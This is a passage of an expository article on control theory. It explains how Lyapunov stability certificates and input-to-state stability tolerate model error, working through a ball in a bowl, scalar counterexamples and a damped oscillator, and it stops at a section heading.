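# Input-to-State Stability and the Robustness of Lyapunov Certificates to Model Error

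## What a Lyapunov certificate proves and where model error enters

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, whose decrease as a system moves proves that the system settles down. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in his 1892 thesis. Engineers adopted it widely during the Cold War for aerospace guidance, and it remains a basic tool of control, the engineering of systems that correct themselves through feedback. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to find Lyapunov functions that nobody could write down by hand, and used computers to check them.

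All of these proofs are about the equations that model a robot, and the real robot's friction and motors differ somewhat from the model's. Some conclusions still hold for the robot when the difference is large, while others are guaranteed only when the model is exact. A short calculation shows how much difference a given proof allows, and input-to-state stability, a property that the mathematician Eduardo Sontag defined in 1989, generalizes the result.

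### A ball in a bowl

A ball slides back and forth in a round bowl with some friction. Its angle θ from the bottom and its angular velocity ω are enough to predict its motion, and together they make up the state x. The rule of motion, dx/dt = f(x), gives the rate at which the state changes. A ball at the bottom with zero velocity stays there, so that state is a rest point. We place the rest point at x = 0 so that |x| measures the distance from it.

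A pendulum obeys the same equation, and the UC Berkeley course handout *Discussion 2 Lyapunov Stability Solns* uses that form. The angular speed ω changes at the rate −a sin θ − bω, where a represents the pull of gravity and b represents friction. The handout proposes the energy V = ½ω² + a(1 − cos θ) as a Lyapunov function. Differentiating V along the motion cancels the gravity terms and leaves dV/dt = −bω². The energy therefore never increases, and showing this does not require solving the equation of motion.

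The states with energy at most c form a sublevel set of V. If c is less than the energy needed to reach the rim, a ball released in this set stays in the set and in the bowl, because it cannot gain energy. A set that a system never leaves once inside is called an invariant set.

### Lyapunov's theorem

The theorem extends this argument to functions unrelated to physical energy. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which studies certificates that language models write and software checks, states it for both continuous and discrete time. In continuous time, V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), where the gradient ∇V points in the direction of V's steepest increase and its length is the slope in that direction. In discrete time, which suits a digital controller, the state jumps from x to F(x) and V changes by V(F(x)) − V(x). Suppose V is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else nearby. If the change in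 V is never positive, the rest point is stable, meaning that states that start close to it stay close. If the change is strictly negative everywhere except at the rest point, the rest point is asymptotically stable, meaning that nearby states also converge to it.

MIT's *Underactuated Robotics* gives a geometric argument for this. Given a small ball around the rest point, some sublevel set of the Lyapunov function fits inside it, and a smaller ball fits inside that sublevel set. The function does not increase along trajectories, so a state that starts in the smaller ball stays in the sublevel set, and therefore in the larger ball.

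A certificate is such a function together with its checked inequalities. We write m(x) for the decrease it proves on the model, so that ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −m(x). The ball's energy is a weak certificate because its decrease, bω², is zero at every turning point, where the ball pauses. It still proves that the ball stays near the bottom. Proving with V alone that the ball comes to rest there requires adding a small term to V that mixes angle and speed. The added term also matters for robustness, because a certificate has no margin to offset model error at a state where it proves no decrease.

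### The central inequality

Let the true system move by

dx/dt = f(x) + d(x),

where f is the model and d is the model error: whatever the model gets wrong about the rate of change at state x. Suppose that |d(x)| is at most ε. Along the true motion V changes at the rate ∇V·f + ∇V·d. The model's certificate bounds the first term by −m(x). The second is largest when the error pushes straight up the slope of V, and then it equals the steepness times the size of the error. So

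dV/dt ≤ −m(x) + |∇V(x)| ε.

Nearly everything about the robustness of Lyapunov certificates comes out of this line. A sublevel set stays invariant if V is still falling everywhere on its boundary, which the inequality guarantees when

ε < the minimum of m(x)/|∇V(x)| over the boundary.

The right-hand side gives the model error that the certificate can tolerate on that set. The certificate's inequalities and the error bound ε must both hold throughout the sublevel set. The state then cannot leave the set, so it never reaches a region where the error has no known bound. A set that the state cannot leave under any error within a stated bound is called a robust invariant set.

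Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build the inequality into the training of a neural network. They train V and the controller together and penalise every sampled state where the right-hand side is not negative enough. Their version lets ε vary from state to state and includes a matrix that records which components of the state the disturbance can reach, so V is not penalised for steepness in the other directions. They require V to decrease only outside a small ball around the rest point.

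Wei and colleagues point out that V remains a valid certificate when multiplied by a positive constant. The budget doesn't change either, because m and |∇V| scale by the same factor. Flattening V this way therefore adds no robustness, which depends on how much V decreases relative to its steepness.

In discrete time the gradient gives way to a Lipschitz constant: a number L such that V changes by at most L times the distance between any two states. If the true next state is F(x) + d(x), then V there exceeds V(F(x)) by at most Lε, and the change over one step is at most −m(x) + Lε, with m(x) now the decrease per step. Checking the boundary is no longer enough, because a jump can carry the state from deep inside the set to the outside without touching the boundary. Every state in the set needs checking. A common form of certificate makes this easy. Suppose that each step of the model shrinks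 V at least by a factor ρ below 1, so that V(F(x)) ≤ ρV(x). From anywhere in the set where V ≤ c, the true system lands at a value of at most ρc + Lε, and that is no more than c as long as

ε ≤ (1 − ρ)c/L.

The constant L has to hold wherever a step can land, which may be slightly outside the region that the designer had in mind.

### Errors that move the rest point

If the bowl is filled with honey, the ball creeps back toward the bottom without overshooting. Its position x is the whole state, and a fair model is dx/dt = −x, with x in centimetres and time in seconds. For V = ½x², the decay rate m is x² and the steepness |∇V| is |x|, so the allowable error m/|∇V| is |x|. To keep the ball within 10 cm of the bottom, the error must stay below 10 cm per second.

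If a steady push of 3 cm per second acts on the ball, the ball stays well within the 10 cm but comes to rest 3 cm to one side of the bottom, where the push and the pull of the bowl balance. A constant error bound, one ε for every state, can never rule out such an offset. Close to the rest point, the decrease m shrinks faster than the steepness, so for any fixed ε the increase that the error could cause eventually exceeds m. The certificate can then prove only that the state ends up in some region around the rest point. This is why Wei and colleagues exempt a small region around the rest point from their decrease condition.

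A proportional error bound, such as |d(x)| ≤ k|x|, shrinks to zero at the rest point. In the honey example the inequality becomes dV/dt ≤ −(1 − k)x², so for any k below 1 the ball goes all the way to the bottom. Whether an error has a proportional bound depends on its physical cause. A tilted table shifts the lowest point of the bowl, so no proportional bound holds. Misjudging the steepness of the bowl or the friction does not move the lowest point, and the resulting error is proportional to the angle or the speed, respectively.

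Two lemmas from Hassan Khalil's textbook *Nonlinear Systems* put numbers on both cases, and *Kinematic control design for wheeled mobile robots with longitudinal and lateral slip* (2021) restates them for a robot whose wheels slip. They assume a certificate with four positive constants: V lies between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|², the proved decrease is at least c₃|x|², and the steepness is at most c₄|x|. Under a proportional bound, exponential convergence to the rest point survives as long as

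k < c₃/c₄.

Under a constant bound, the state ends up within a distance

(c₄/c₃) · √(c₂/c₁) · ε/θ

of rest, where θ is a number below 1 that leaves some decrease over, so that the state arrives in finite time. The error must also be small enough for this region to fit inside the one where the certificate holds. The square root is a penalty for the shape of V. Where the sublevel sets are long and thin, a state can be close to rest in one direction and, at the same value of V, far from it in another. If c₂ is a hundred times c₁, the guaranteed region is ten times wider than it would be for round sets, and the largest error that the lemma admits is ten times smaller. None of this need reflect anything in the real system. A different V for the same system may give a much better figure.

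To get a proportional bound, an engineer needs a model that shares the true system's rest point and whose rule of motion has a similar slope there. *Learning Lyapunov Operators for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proves that exponential stability near the rest point survives every error that leaves the rest point in place and is small enough in both value and slope. The lemma proves only that a small enough size exists, but one can compute such a size from Khalil's constants.

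Some model errors shrink faster than in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium. *Stability Transfer for Autonomous Systems via Higher-Order Taylor-Truncated Lyapunov Certificates* (2026) uses a Taylor polynomial of degree p as its model, so the error is at most K|x|ᵖ⁺¹. If the budget m/|∇V| is at least μ|x|ᶜ, with c smaller than p + 1, the error is within budget at every distance below (μ/K)^(1/(p + 1 − c)). There is therefore a neighbourhood of the equilibrium where the error is harmless for any K, though a larger K makes it smaller.

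### Input-to-state stability

The lemmas above depend on quadratic bounds, which many systems do not satisfy. To generalize them, control theorists replace the constants with comparison functions. A class K function is continuous, starts at zero and is strictly increasing. If it also grows without bound, it belongs to class K∞. A class KL function β(r, t) is a class K function of r at each fixed time t, and decreases to zero as t grows with r fixed. These functions can describe a quantity that is small when the error is small, or one that eventually dies away, without specifying a formula.

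A system is input-to-state stable, or ISS, if there are a β of class KL and a γ of class K such that, from every starting state and under every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d|).

The left side is the state's distance from rest at time t. The term β(|x(0)|, t) is the remaining effect of the starting position, which shrinks toward zero over time. The disturbance's largest size is sup|d|, and the function γ, called the gain, converts it into a distance. Once β is negligible, only the gain term limits how far the state can be from rest. With no disturbance, the second term is zero and the inequality describes ordinary convergence to rest.

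For the ball in honey, the inequality is |x(t)| ≤ e⁻ᵗ|x(0)| + sup|d|. A ball that starts 8 cm from the bottom, under an error of at most 3 cm per second, is within about 3.05 cm of the bottom after five seconds. In *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, Sontag starts from the corresponding estimate for linear systems, whose two terms can be written explicitly, and arrives at ISS by asking how that estimate changes under nonlinear changes of coordinates.

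The slides *Introduction to input-to-state stability* (Dashkovskiy, 2025) motivate ISS with questions about a system that settles when left alone. Under a bounded disturbance, does the motion continue for all time and stay bounded? Does a small disturbance have a small effect? If the disturbance fades away, does the state return to rest? The answers are all yes for linear systems and for ISS systems, but not for nonlinear systems in general. The slipping robot shows the last of these behaviours in simulation, where its tracking errors go to zero from about 45 seconds on, when the sideways slip and the changes in the forward slip die out.

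ISS treats d as an external signal, but model error depends on the state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on controllers that learn from data, takes the usual approach of combining model error and outside disturbances in a single bounded term. This is valid because a proof that covers every signal of size ε also covers the one the real system produces, but it is conservative because most of those signals are nothing like the real error.

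An equivalent form of ISS fits model error more closely. Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, review a theorem that a system is ISS if and only if it has a stability margin, which is a function ρ of class K∞ such that the system still converges to rest under any disturbance of size at most ρ(|x|), including one that depends on the state. So every ISS system tolerates some error that vanishes at rest.

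Sontag acknowledges that the theory addresses whether gains exist, not what their values are. Knowing that a gain exists is not much help to an engineer with a robot and an estimate of ε, who needs to find an explicit V (an ISS-Lyapunov function, in this setting) and compute the numbers. The definition is also global, while most real guarantees are local. For such systems the inequality holds only for starting states and disturbances below a certain size, just as a ball stays in a bowl only if no push is hard enough to send it over the rim.

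### Silent certificates and failed systems

If the error exceeds the budget, the inequality no longer shows that V falls, so the certificate supports no conclusion about the true system. The system fails when the ball leaves the bowl or the robot leaves the safe region. Losing the certificate's guarantee is different from system failure, but the two are easily confused because both are reported as a loss of stability at some level of error.

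The error that a proof tolerates can be much smaller than the error that the system tolerates, and the gap between them is the proof's conservatism. In the example of the ball in honey, the proportional budget is k < 1. Suppose the honey is much thinner than the model assumes, so that the true error is d = −10x. This error is ten times the budget, so the certificate guarantees nothing, yet the ball returns to the bottom eleven times as fast as the model predicts. The certificate doesn't cover this case because its central inequality uses only the size of the error, not its direction. An error of +10x has the same size but would make the ball run away.

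A certificate can also fail to apply solely because of how the model error is bounded. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) tests a method that certifies planned motions from scarce data, using a separate error bound for each component of the state. Replacing these bounds with a single number for all components pushed every plan out of the region where the certificate applies, so the share of certified plans fell to zero even though the systems and their errors had not changed.

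The search for V may also fail. A Lyapunov function is a sufficient condition for stability. Theorems guarantee that a suitable one exists for a stable system, but they mostly give no way to construct it. The checking program of Wei and colleagues can return success, failure or "unknown", which means that it reached its depth limit before it could decide. "Failure" means only that the function under test violates its inequality at some state, and another function might pass.

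A certificate can pass every check and the system can still fail if the bound ε is wrong, so it is dangerous to treat the certificate alone as proof of safety. Wei and colleagues describe their guarantee as "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself" and leave finding that bound to others. If an engineer assumes the push on the ball is at most 8 cm per second when it is really 12, the proof that the ball stays within 10 cm of the bottom will still pass every check, but the ball will come to rest 12 cm from the bottom.

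## Scalar equations: stable without error, unstable with it

The pull that brings the ball back through honey grows with distance, so the ball tolerates a larger error the farther out it is. A magnet's pull fades with distance instead. A system with a fading pull may settle from every starting point and still be easy to upset, and one state variable is enough to show it. Take

dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) + d,

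where x is a single number and d is the model error. The pull x/(1 + x²) is strongest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5, and weakens beyond that. With no error, V = ½x² decreases at the rate x²/(1 + x²), which is positive everywhere except at rest, so the state converges from every start. It can take a while: with time in seconds, getting from x = 100 to x = 1 takes about 5,000 seconds.

With an error of size at most ε, the central inequality becomes dV/dt ≤ −x²/(1 + x²) + |x|ε. The interval [−r, r] is a sublevel set of V, and the state cannot leave it if

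ε ≤ r/(1 + r²).

If ε is any larger, a constant outward error of size ε exceeds the pull at r and drives the state out of the interval. The interval is therefore invariant under all errors of size ε exactly when the condition holds. The condition is not conservative, because in one dimension an error can only point inward or outward, and the proof assumes it points outward.

For ε = 0.1, the condition holds for r between about 0.10 and 9.90. Under a constant error of +0.1, a state that starts at 9.8 decreases and settles at about 0.10, while one that starts at 10 increases, at first by only 0.001 per second, and never returns. If ε exceeds 0.5, the error is stronger than the maximum pull, so no interval is safe.

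For small ε the outer edge lies at about 1/ε, so a constant error of any size drives the state to infinity if it starts far enough out. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) uses this equation to make that point. The system is therefore not ISS. An ISS system has a stability margin that grows without bound as the state moves away from rest, but here the tolerated error never exceeds 0.5.

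### Sontag's counterexample

One might hope that an error which dies out is harmless to a stable system. Sontag, in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives a counterexample:

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d.

With d = 0, the equation ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)d describes the ball in honey. The term d is a disturbance at the actuator, the motor or valve that applies the control. Its effect on the motion grows with distance from the origin, so the model error is (x² + 1)d. Suppose d(t) = (2t + 2)^(−1/2), which starts at about 0.71 and fades to zero. The solution starting from x = √2 is then x(t) = (2t + 2)^(1/2), which goes to infinity. To check this, substitute x and d into the right-hand side, which gives (−(2t + 2) + (2t + 3))/√(2t + 2) = 1/√(2t + 2), the derivative of x.

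At the edge of [−r, r], the pull is r and the worst push is (r² + 1)ε, so the interval is invariant exactly when ε ≤ r/(1 + r²). This is the same condition as before because invariance depends only on the ratio of pull to push, and the ratio is the same whether the pull weakens with distance, as in the fading-pull equation, or the push grows, as in Sontag's.

The condition also explains how a fading disturbance can prevent convergence. As d shrinks, the outer edge of the protected region moves out, but the state stays just outside it. After 49 seconds, the disturbance is down to 0.1, the edge is at 9.90 and the state is at 10. If the state had been at 9.8 then, it would have returned to rest. *A remark on the converging-input converging-state property* (Sontag, 2002) proves more generally that, under a disturbance that fades to zero, every trajectory that stays bounded and within the undisturbed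 system's basin of attraction converges. So if a system is globally stable when undisturbed, a fading disturbance can prevent convergence only by making the state unbounded.

The two equations differ in how fast the state can diverge. In the fading-pull equation, the state cannot move outward faster than |d|, so it cannot reach infinity in finite time. In Sontag's equation, a constant d = 1 sends the state from rest to infinity in about 2.4 seconds. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give a similar equation, dx/dt = −3x + (1 + 2x²)d, in which d = 1 takes the state from 2 to infinity in about 0.4 seconds. If the state starts anywhere between 0 and 1, the same disturbance only moves it to 0.5, so a simulation that started near rest would not reveal this divergence.

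### An ISS system with a large offset

Now let the pull grow as the cube of the distance:

dx/dt = −x³ + d.

The interval [−r, r] is invariant exactly when ε ≤ r³. Invariant intervals therefore exist for every error bound ε, however large, and the state ends up within ε^(1/3) of rest from every start. The system is ISS with a cube-root gain. But a constant error of 0.001 moves the rest point to 0.1, a hundred times the size of the error, and an error of one millionth moves it to 0.01, ten thousand times the size of the error. The cubic pull is so weak near rest that the state has to move far relative to the size of the error before the pull balances it.

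| Equation | Error tolerated on [−r, r] | Worst final offset, ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey: −x + d | r | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fading pull: −x/(1 + x²) + d | r/(1 + r²) | 0.001, from starts within about 1,000 | 0.10, from starts within 9.90 | unbounded |
| Sontag: −x + (x² + 1)d | r/(1 + r²) | 0.001, from starts within about 1,000 | 0.10, from starts within 9.90 | unbounded |
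| Cubic: −x³ + d | r³ | 0.1 | 0.46 | 1 |

If the error is known to be below 0.001 and the system never starts more than a few units from rest, the fading-pull system is a hundred times more accurate than the cubic one, even though only the cubic one is ISS. ISS guarantees that the offset shrinks to zero as the error does, but not that the offset is small for the actual error.

### ISS-Lyapunov functions

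For these equations we could read the gain off the formula. In general a proof of ISS needs a Lyapunov function that accounts for the disturbance. An ISS-Lyapunov function is a smooth function V, lying between two class K∞ functions α₁(|x|) and α₂(|x|), that satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|)

for every state and every disturbance, with α and σ also of class K∞. The first term is a guaranteed decrease that depends only on the state, and the second is the most that the disturbance can add.

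For the cubic equation V = ½x² works, as Dashkovskiy and colleagues show. Its rate of change is −x⁴ + xd, and the product xd is never more than ¼x⁴ + ¾|d|^(4/3), by Young's inequality. Hence

dV/dt ≤ −¾x⁴ + ¾|d|^(4/3).

The right-hand side is negative whenever |x| exceeds |d|^(1/3), which is exactly the true offset.

The general proof that such a V implies ISS goes as follows. Let D be the largest size of the disturbance, and let R be the distance at which α(R) = 2σ(D). Beyond R the disturbance can cancel at most half of the guaranteed decrease, so V falls at a rate of at least ½α(|x|). Now consider the sublevel set where V ≤ α₂(R). Every state outside it is farther than R from rest, so V keeps falling until the state enters, at a rate that depends only on V itself. That decay supplies the function β in the ISS inequality. On the boundary of the set V is still not increasing, so the state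 can't leave again. Inside, α₁(|x|) is at most α₂(R), which gives the gain

γ(D) = α₁⁻¹(α₂(α⁻¹(2σ(D)))).

In the cubic example, this formula gives a bound of 0.119 for an error of 0.001, while the true offset is 0.1. The bound is larger than the offset because half of the decrease is reserved to ensure that the state gets within the bound.

The proof needs α to grow without bound, since otherwise no distance R would satisfy α(R) = 2σ(D) for large D. The fading-pull equation fails this requirement for V = ½x², because the decrease x²/(1 + x²) levels off at 1 while the possible increase |x|ε keeps growing with |x|.

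In 1995 Sontag and Yuan Wang proved the converse. As stated in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (Mironchenko, 2024), their theorem is that a system whose rule of motion is Lipschitz on bounded sets is ISS if and only if it has an infinitely differentiable ISS-Lyapunov function. So if an engineer searches for such a function for an ISS system of this kind, there is one to find.

An ISS system still converges under every disturbance within its stability margin, meaning of size at most ρ(|x|), so Sontag and Wang's proof builds these disturbances into the equation and treats the result as a system with bounded uncertainty. An older kind of converse theorem then provides a Lyapunov function that decreases under all of that uncertainty at once, and a slight modification of it is an ISS-Lyapunov function for the original system. In *Converse Lyapunov theorem for input-to-state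 stability of infinite-dimensional systems*, Bachmann and Mironchenko (2026) leave the equation unchanged and consider only the disturbances that stay within the margin along the trajectory. This lets them treat systems whose state is a whole function, such as the temperature along a rod. For linear systems of this type, *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems* (2024) had called the converse theorem a challenging open problem. Nobody had constructed a suitable ISS-Lyapunov function even for a rod whose temperature is set at its ends, and Bachmann and Mironchenko prove that one exists.

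The Sontag–Wang theorem does not supply a computable gain. Converse theorems typically define the Lyapunov function V by a worst case over all future trajectories, as in the construction that Lars Grüne writes out for systems without disturbances in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*. Evaluating such a V requires already knowing how the system behaves, which is what V was supposed to establish. Mironchenko notes that there is no general method for constructing ISS-Lyapunov functions, and that a direct construction is rarely feasible for large systems. Computable gains do exist for special classes. For certain linear systems with infinitely many state variables, *Estimation of the input-to-state stability gain functions from finite-dimensional approximations* (2026) derives one from finite approximations of the system.

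### Grüne's version, which preserves the gain

Dashkovskiy and colleagues point out that even when an ISS-Lyapunov function is available, the gain in the Lyapunov condition generally differs from the gain in the ISS inequality. The gain term in the ISS inequality depends on the largest disturbance, so the bound stays at the level of the peak even after the disturbance fades. ISS does imply that the state converges once the disturbance has died out, but it gives no explicit rate.

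Grüne, in *Input–to–state dynamical stability and its Lyapunov function characterization*, repairs both defects by letting old disturbances fade from the estimate. Let μ(r, t) be the solution at time t of a scalar decay equation dμ/dt = −g(μ) that starts at r. A system is input-to-state dynamically stable, or ISDS, if

|x(t)| ≤ max{ μ(η(|x(0)|), t), sup over s ≤ t of μ(γ(|d(s)|), t − s) }.

The function η allows for an initial overshoot. In the second term, γ converts the disturbance at each past moment s into a distance, which decays over the t − s seconds since. The effects of the starting state and of past disturbances decay by the same law.

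Every ISDS system is ISS with the same gain γ. Conversely, an ISS system with gain γ is ISDS with any slightly larger gain. The advantage of ISDS is a better converse theorem. For any chosen tolerance, say 1%, an ISDS system has a Lyapunov function, smooth away from the equilibrium, that reproduces the decay rate, the overshoot and the gain to within that tolerance. If the function is allowed to be discontinuous, it can reproduce them exactly.

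For the cubic equation, Grüne takes V = |x|, reserves a quarter of the decay rate |x|³ for convergence, and lets the disturbance cancel the rest, so V still falls whenever |d| ≤ ¾|x|³. The gain is then γ(r) = (4r/3)^(1/3), and an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.11. Reserving only 1% would lower the bound to 0.1003, but the guaranteed convergence would be 25 times slower. Grüne describes this trade-off between gain and speed as typical.

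If the error of 0.001 stops, the ISDS bound takes about 500 seconds to fall from 0.11 to half that, while the true state takes 150 seconds to fall from 0.1 to 0.05.

The gain also yields a stability margin. If the error depends on the state and satisfies γ(|d|) ≤ |x|, the system still converges to rest at the rate μ. For the cubic equation, this condition guarantees convergence for errors up to ¾|x|³, although the system tolerates errors up to any fixed fraction of |x|³ below one. Plain ISS guarantees that some margin exists, but Grüne notes that its size is difficult to estimate from the ISS inequality. Accurate gains also matter when systems are connected in a loop, because the small-gain theorem of Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) uses the gains of the parts to establish that the loop is stable.

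### Changing the feedback to obtain ISS

Sontag's counterexample comes from ordinary control design. The system is dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u, where u is the control. With u = 0, any nonzero state moves away from the equilibrium at 0. The obvious feedback, u = −2x/(x² + 1), cancels the factor x² + 1 and leaves dx/dt = −x. If the actuator delivers u + d instead of u, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d, so the factor now multiplies the error d.

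Sontag's fix is to subtract a further x from the control. The system becomes

dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d,

and the cubic term now outgrows the disturbance. The condition for [−r, r] to be invariant is ε ≤ r + r/(1 + r²), whose right-hand side increases without limit. A constant disturbance of 1, which sent the original design to infinity in seconds, moves the new one to 0.57. A disturbance of 0.1 moves it to 0.05, half the offset of the original.

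The control enters the equation linearly here. Sontag proved in 1989 that if some feedback makes such a system globally asymptotically stable, then a modified feedback makes it ISS with respect to disturbances at the actuator.

A short calculation shows why, for a single control. Suppose the original feedback has a Lyapunov function V with decrease m(x), and let b(x) be the rate at which one unit of control changes V. A disturbance d then adds b·d to dV/dt. Subtract b from the control, and the disturbance and the correction together contribute −b² + b·d, which is never more than d²/4. So

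dV/dt ≤ −m(x) + d²/4,

and V is an ISS-Lyapunov function provided that m grows without bound. If it does not, rescaling V beforehand makes it do so.

The robustness requires more control effort. At x = 10, the original controller in Sontag's example applies a control of about −0.2, while the modified one applies −10.2. If the required control exceeds a real motor's limit, the theorem no longer describes the system.

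The theorem also covers only errors that act through the actuator. In a scalar equation whose control always has some effect, every model error is equivalent to an error at the actuator. But a robot usually has more state variables than motors, and many of its errors act where no motor can directly oppose them.

*Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization* (Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag, 2004) extends the result to systems in which the control enters linearly and no stabilizing feedback is known, as long as some control signal can steer the system to rest from every starting state. The feedback may have to be discontinuous, but it still tolerates small errors in state measurements. When the control enters nonlinearly, Dashkovskiy and colleagues report a weaker guarantee, that the modified system is ISS only after a state-dependent factor rescales the disturbance.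 They add that these theorems establish when a suitable feedback exists but not how to choose one.

### Integral ISS

The fading-pull system is not ISS, but it can withstand a disturbance whose total size over time is finite. Its pull always points toward rest, so only the disturbance can move the state outward. If |d| adds up to 3 over all time, the state can get at most 3 units farther from rest than it started, whatever the timing. As the remaining disturbance runs out, the pull brings the state back to rest.

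Integral ISS expresses this kind of robustness. A system has the property if there are class K∞ functions α and γ and a class KL function β such that

α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ γ(|d(s)|) ds.

The bound depends on the accumulated disturbance instead of its peak. Angeli, Sontag and Wang prove that a system is integral ISS exactly when it is globally asymptotically stable without disturbances and every disturbance with a finite integral of this kind leaves the state bounded. The matching Lyapunov condition uses the same inequality as ISS, except that the guaranteed decrease may shrink as the state moves away from the origin, as long as it stays positive. The function V = ½ ln(1 + x²) satisfies this condition for the fading-pull equation, since dV/dt is at most −x²/(1 + x²)² + ½|d|.

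Every ISS system is integral ISS. Sontag's counterexample is neither ISS nor integral ISS, because a disturbance of 1 that lasts 2.4 seconds has a finite total and still takes the state to infinity. The interval condition cannot be used to distinguish this counterexample from the fading-pull equation, because the condition does not depend on how fast the state escapes.

A practical problem with a robot arm that rotates and extends motivated much of the work behind this Lyapunov condition. In Sontag's account, a standard controller brings the arm to any fixed target, but certain bounded moving targets excite a resonance that makes the arm's motion grow without limit. The arm is therefore not ISS, but it is integral ISS, which helps explain why the controller is useful despite the resonance.

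Integral ISS is usually too weak for model error. The error from a wrong friction coefficient or a tilted table persists, and under a constant error of 0.1 the integral grows for as long as the system runs. After enough time the bound allows any given state, including those on the fading-pull system's trajectory that started at 10 and never came back.

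## A damped oscillator: computing the tolerated error

The interval conditions for the scalar equations were exact. With two state variables, the error can point in any direction, so a proof has to allow for the worst direction at every state and may account for an error that never occurs in the system. For a weight on a spring with a damper, a few lines of algebra give both the error that a proof tolerates and the error at which the system fails. Comparing the two shows how conservative the proof is.

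Let q be the position of the weight and v its velocity, in units that make the mass, stiffness and damping all equal to 1. Then dq/dt = v and dv/dt = −q − v, or

dx/dt = Ax, with A = [[0, 1], [−1, −1]].

Left alone, the weight swings back and forth about once every seven seconds, and the swings shrink as e^(−t/2).

### A quadratic certificate

The energy of the oscillator, like that of the ball in the bowl, leaves no margin for error at the turning points. For a linear system, engineers usually look for a quadratic function V = xᵀPx instead, where P is a symmetric matrix. Its rate of change on the model is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. Setting this equal to −|x|² gives the Lyapunov equation

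AᵀP + PA = −I,

which is three linear equations for the three unknown entries of P. The solution is P = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], so the certificate is

V₁ = 1.5q² + qv + v².

The eigenvalues of P are about 1.809 and 0.691. V₁ therefore lies between 0.691|x|² and 1.809|x|², and its steepness is at most 2 · 1.809|x| = 3.618|x|. Under a proportional error bound |d| ≤ k|x|, the central inequality becomes dV₁/dt ≤ −(1 − 3.618k)|x|², and the weight still comes to rest for every

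k < 1/3.618 ≈ 0.276.

If the error is linear, so that d = Δx for some matrix Δ, then k is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector. A 27% error in the damping coefficient is within the tolerated limit, as is any other linear error of the same size.

### The stability radius

The stability radius of A is the size of the smallest Δ for which A + Δ is no longer stable. *Subspace Method for the Estimation of Large-Scale Structured Real Stability Radius* (2021) also calls it the distance to instability. The radius depends on what kinds of error Δ may represent.

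Suppose first that Δ is a fixed real matrix. A two-by-two system is stable when its trace is negative and its determinant is positive, and A has trace −1 and determinant 1. A two-by-two matrix that stretches vectors by at most δ has a trace of at most 2δ, so raising the trace of A to zero requires an error of size at least 0.5. Adding 0.5 to both diagonal entries makes the trace zero, and the weight then oscillates forever. Making the determinant zero requires a larger error of size 0.618. The real stability radius is therefore 0.5.

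Some errors depend on past states. A motor that lags behind its command, for example, produces a force that depends on where the weight was a moment ago, and this force can push in time with the swing. The H∞ norm determines how strong the force must be to sustain the oscillation. It is the largest ratio, over all frequencies and directions, of the response's amplitude to that of a sinusoidal disturbance. For the oscillator it is 2.31, reached at about 0.83 radians per second, so an error that feeds back 1/2.31 of the response with the right delay keeps the oscillation going by itself. A matrix of complex numbers can represent that combination of size and delay. *Approximating the Real Structured Stability Radius with Frobenius Norm Bounded Perturbations* (Guglielmi, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2017) notes that the complex stability radius is the reciprocal of the H∞ norm, which here is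 √3/4, or about 0.433. A fixed real matrix cannot supply the delay, so it must be larger to destabilize the oscillator.

The real radius also depends on the norm used to measure Δ. Guglielmi and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In that norm, the error that cancels the damping has size 0.707 and the error that brings the determinant to zero still has size 0.618, so the real radius becomes 0.618. Their algorithm handles large sparse systems but finds only upper bounds on the radius. An engineer can't use such a bound as a guarantee, because a smaller error might also destabilize the system.

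Many of the errors counted so far are physically impossible. The rate of change of position is the velocity by definition, so the model can be wrong only in its second equation. The structured stability radius accounts for this by restricting the perturbed matrix to the form A + BΔC, where B and C determine which entries the error can change. If only the force is uncertain, a fixed error must remove all of the stiffness or all of the damping to destabilize the oscillator, and the radius doubles to 1. The tolerated error certified by V₁ also rises, from 0.276 to 0.447, because only the slope of V₁ in the velocity direction now matters.

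*Computation of structured stability radii for Dissipative-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) writes the matrix as A = J − R, where J only moves energy around and R damps it. It restricts the errors further, to those that preserve this split, so R may weaken but can never add energy. For the oscillator, an error in R alone would then have to remove all the damping to destroy asymptotic stability.

### A better Lyapunov function

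V₁ came from asking for a decrease of exactly |x|², and nothing recommends that choice except convenience. Consider

V₂ = q² + qv + v²

instead. Differentiating it along the motion gives dV₂/dt = −V₂. The decrease is now largest where V₂ is large, which is also where V₂ tends to be steep. At each state the budget m/|∇V| is

(q² + qv + v²) / √((2q + v)² + (q + 2v)²),

and its smallest value at distance 1 from rest is √3/4. So V₂ proves stability for every k below 0.433, the complex stability radius. No quadratic function can do better. One that covered every error of size k would also rule out instability under errors with memory, and at 0.433 one of those destabilizes the oscillator.

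The remaining gap, from 0.433 to 0.5, comes from using one Lyapunov function for all errors. For any fixed error Δ of size 0.45, the matrix A + Δ is stable and has its own quadratic Lyapunov function.

Comparing the two certificates only by the constants in Khalil's lemma would favor V₁, even though V₂ certifies a larger tolerated error. V₂ decreases at a rate of at least 0.5|x|² and has a steepness of at most 3|x|, so the formula c₃/c₄ gives 0.167, compared with 0.276 for V₁. The value for V₂ is lower because the lemma combines the weakest decrease with the greatest steepness, although these occur in different directions.

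### Errors that do not vanish at rest

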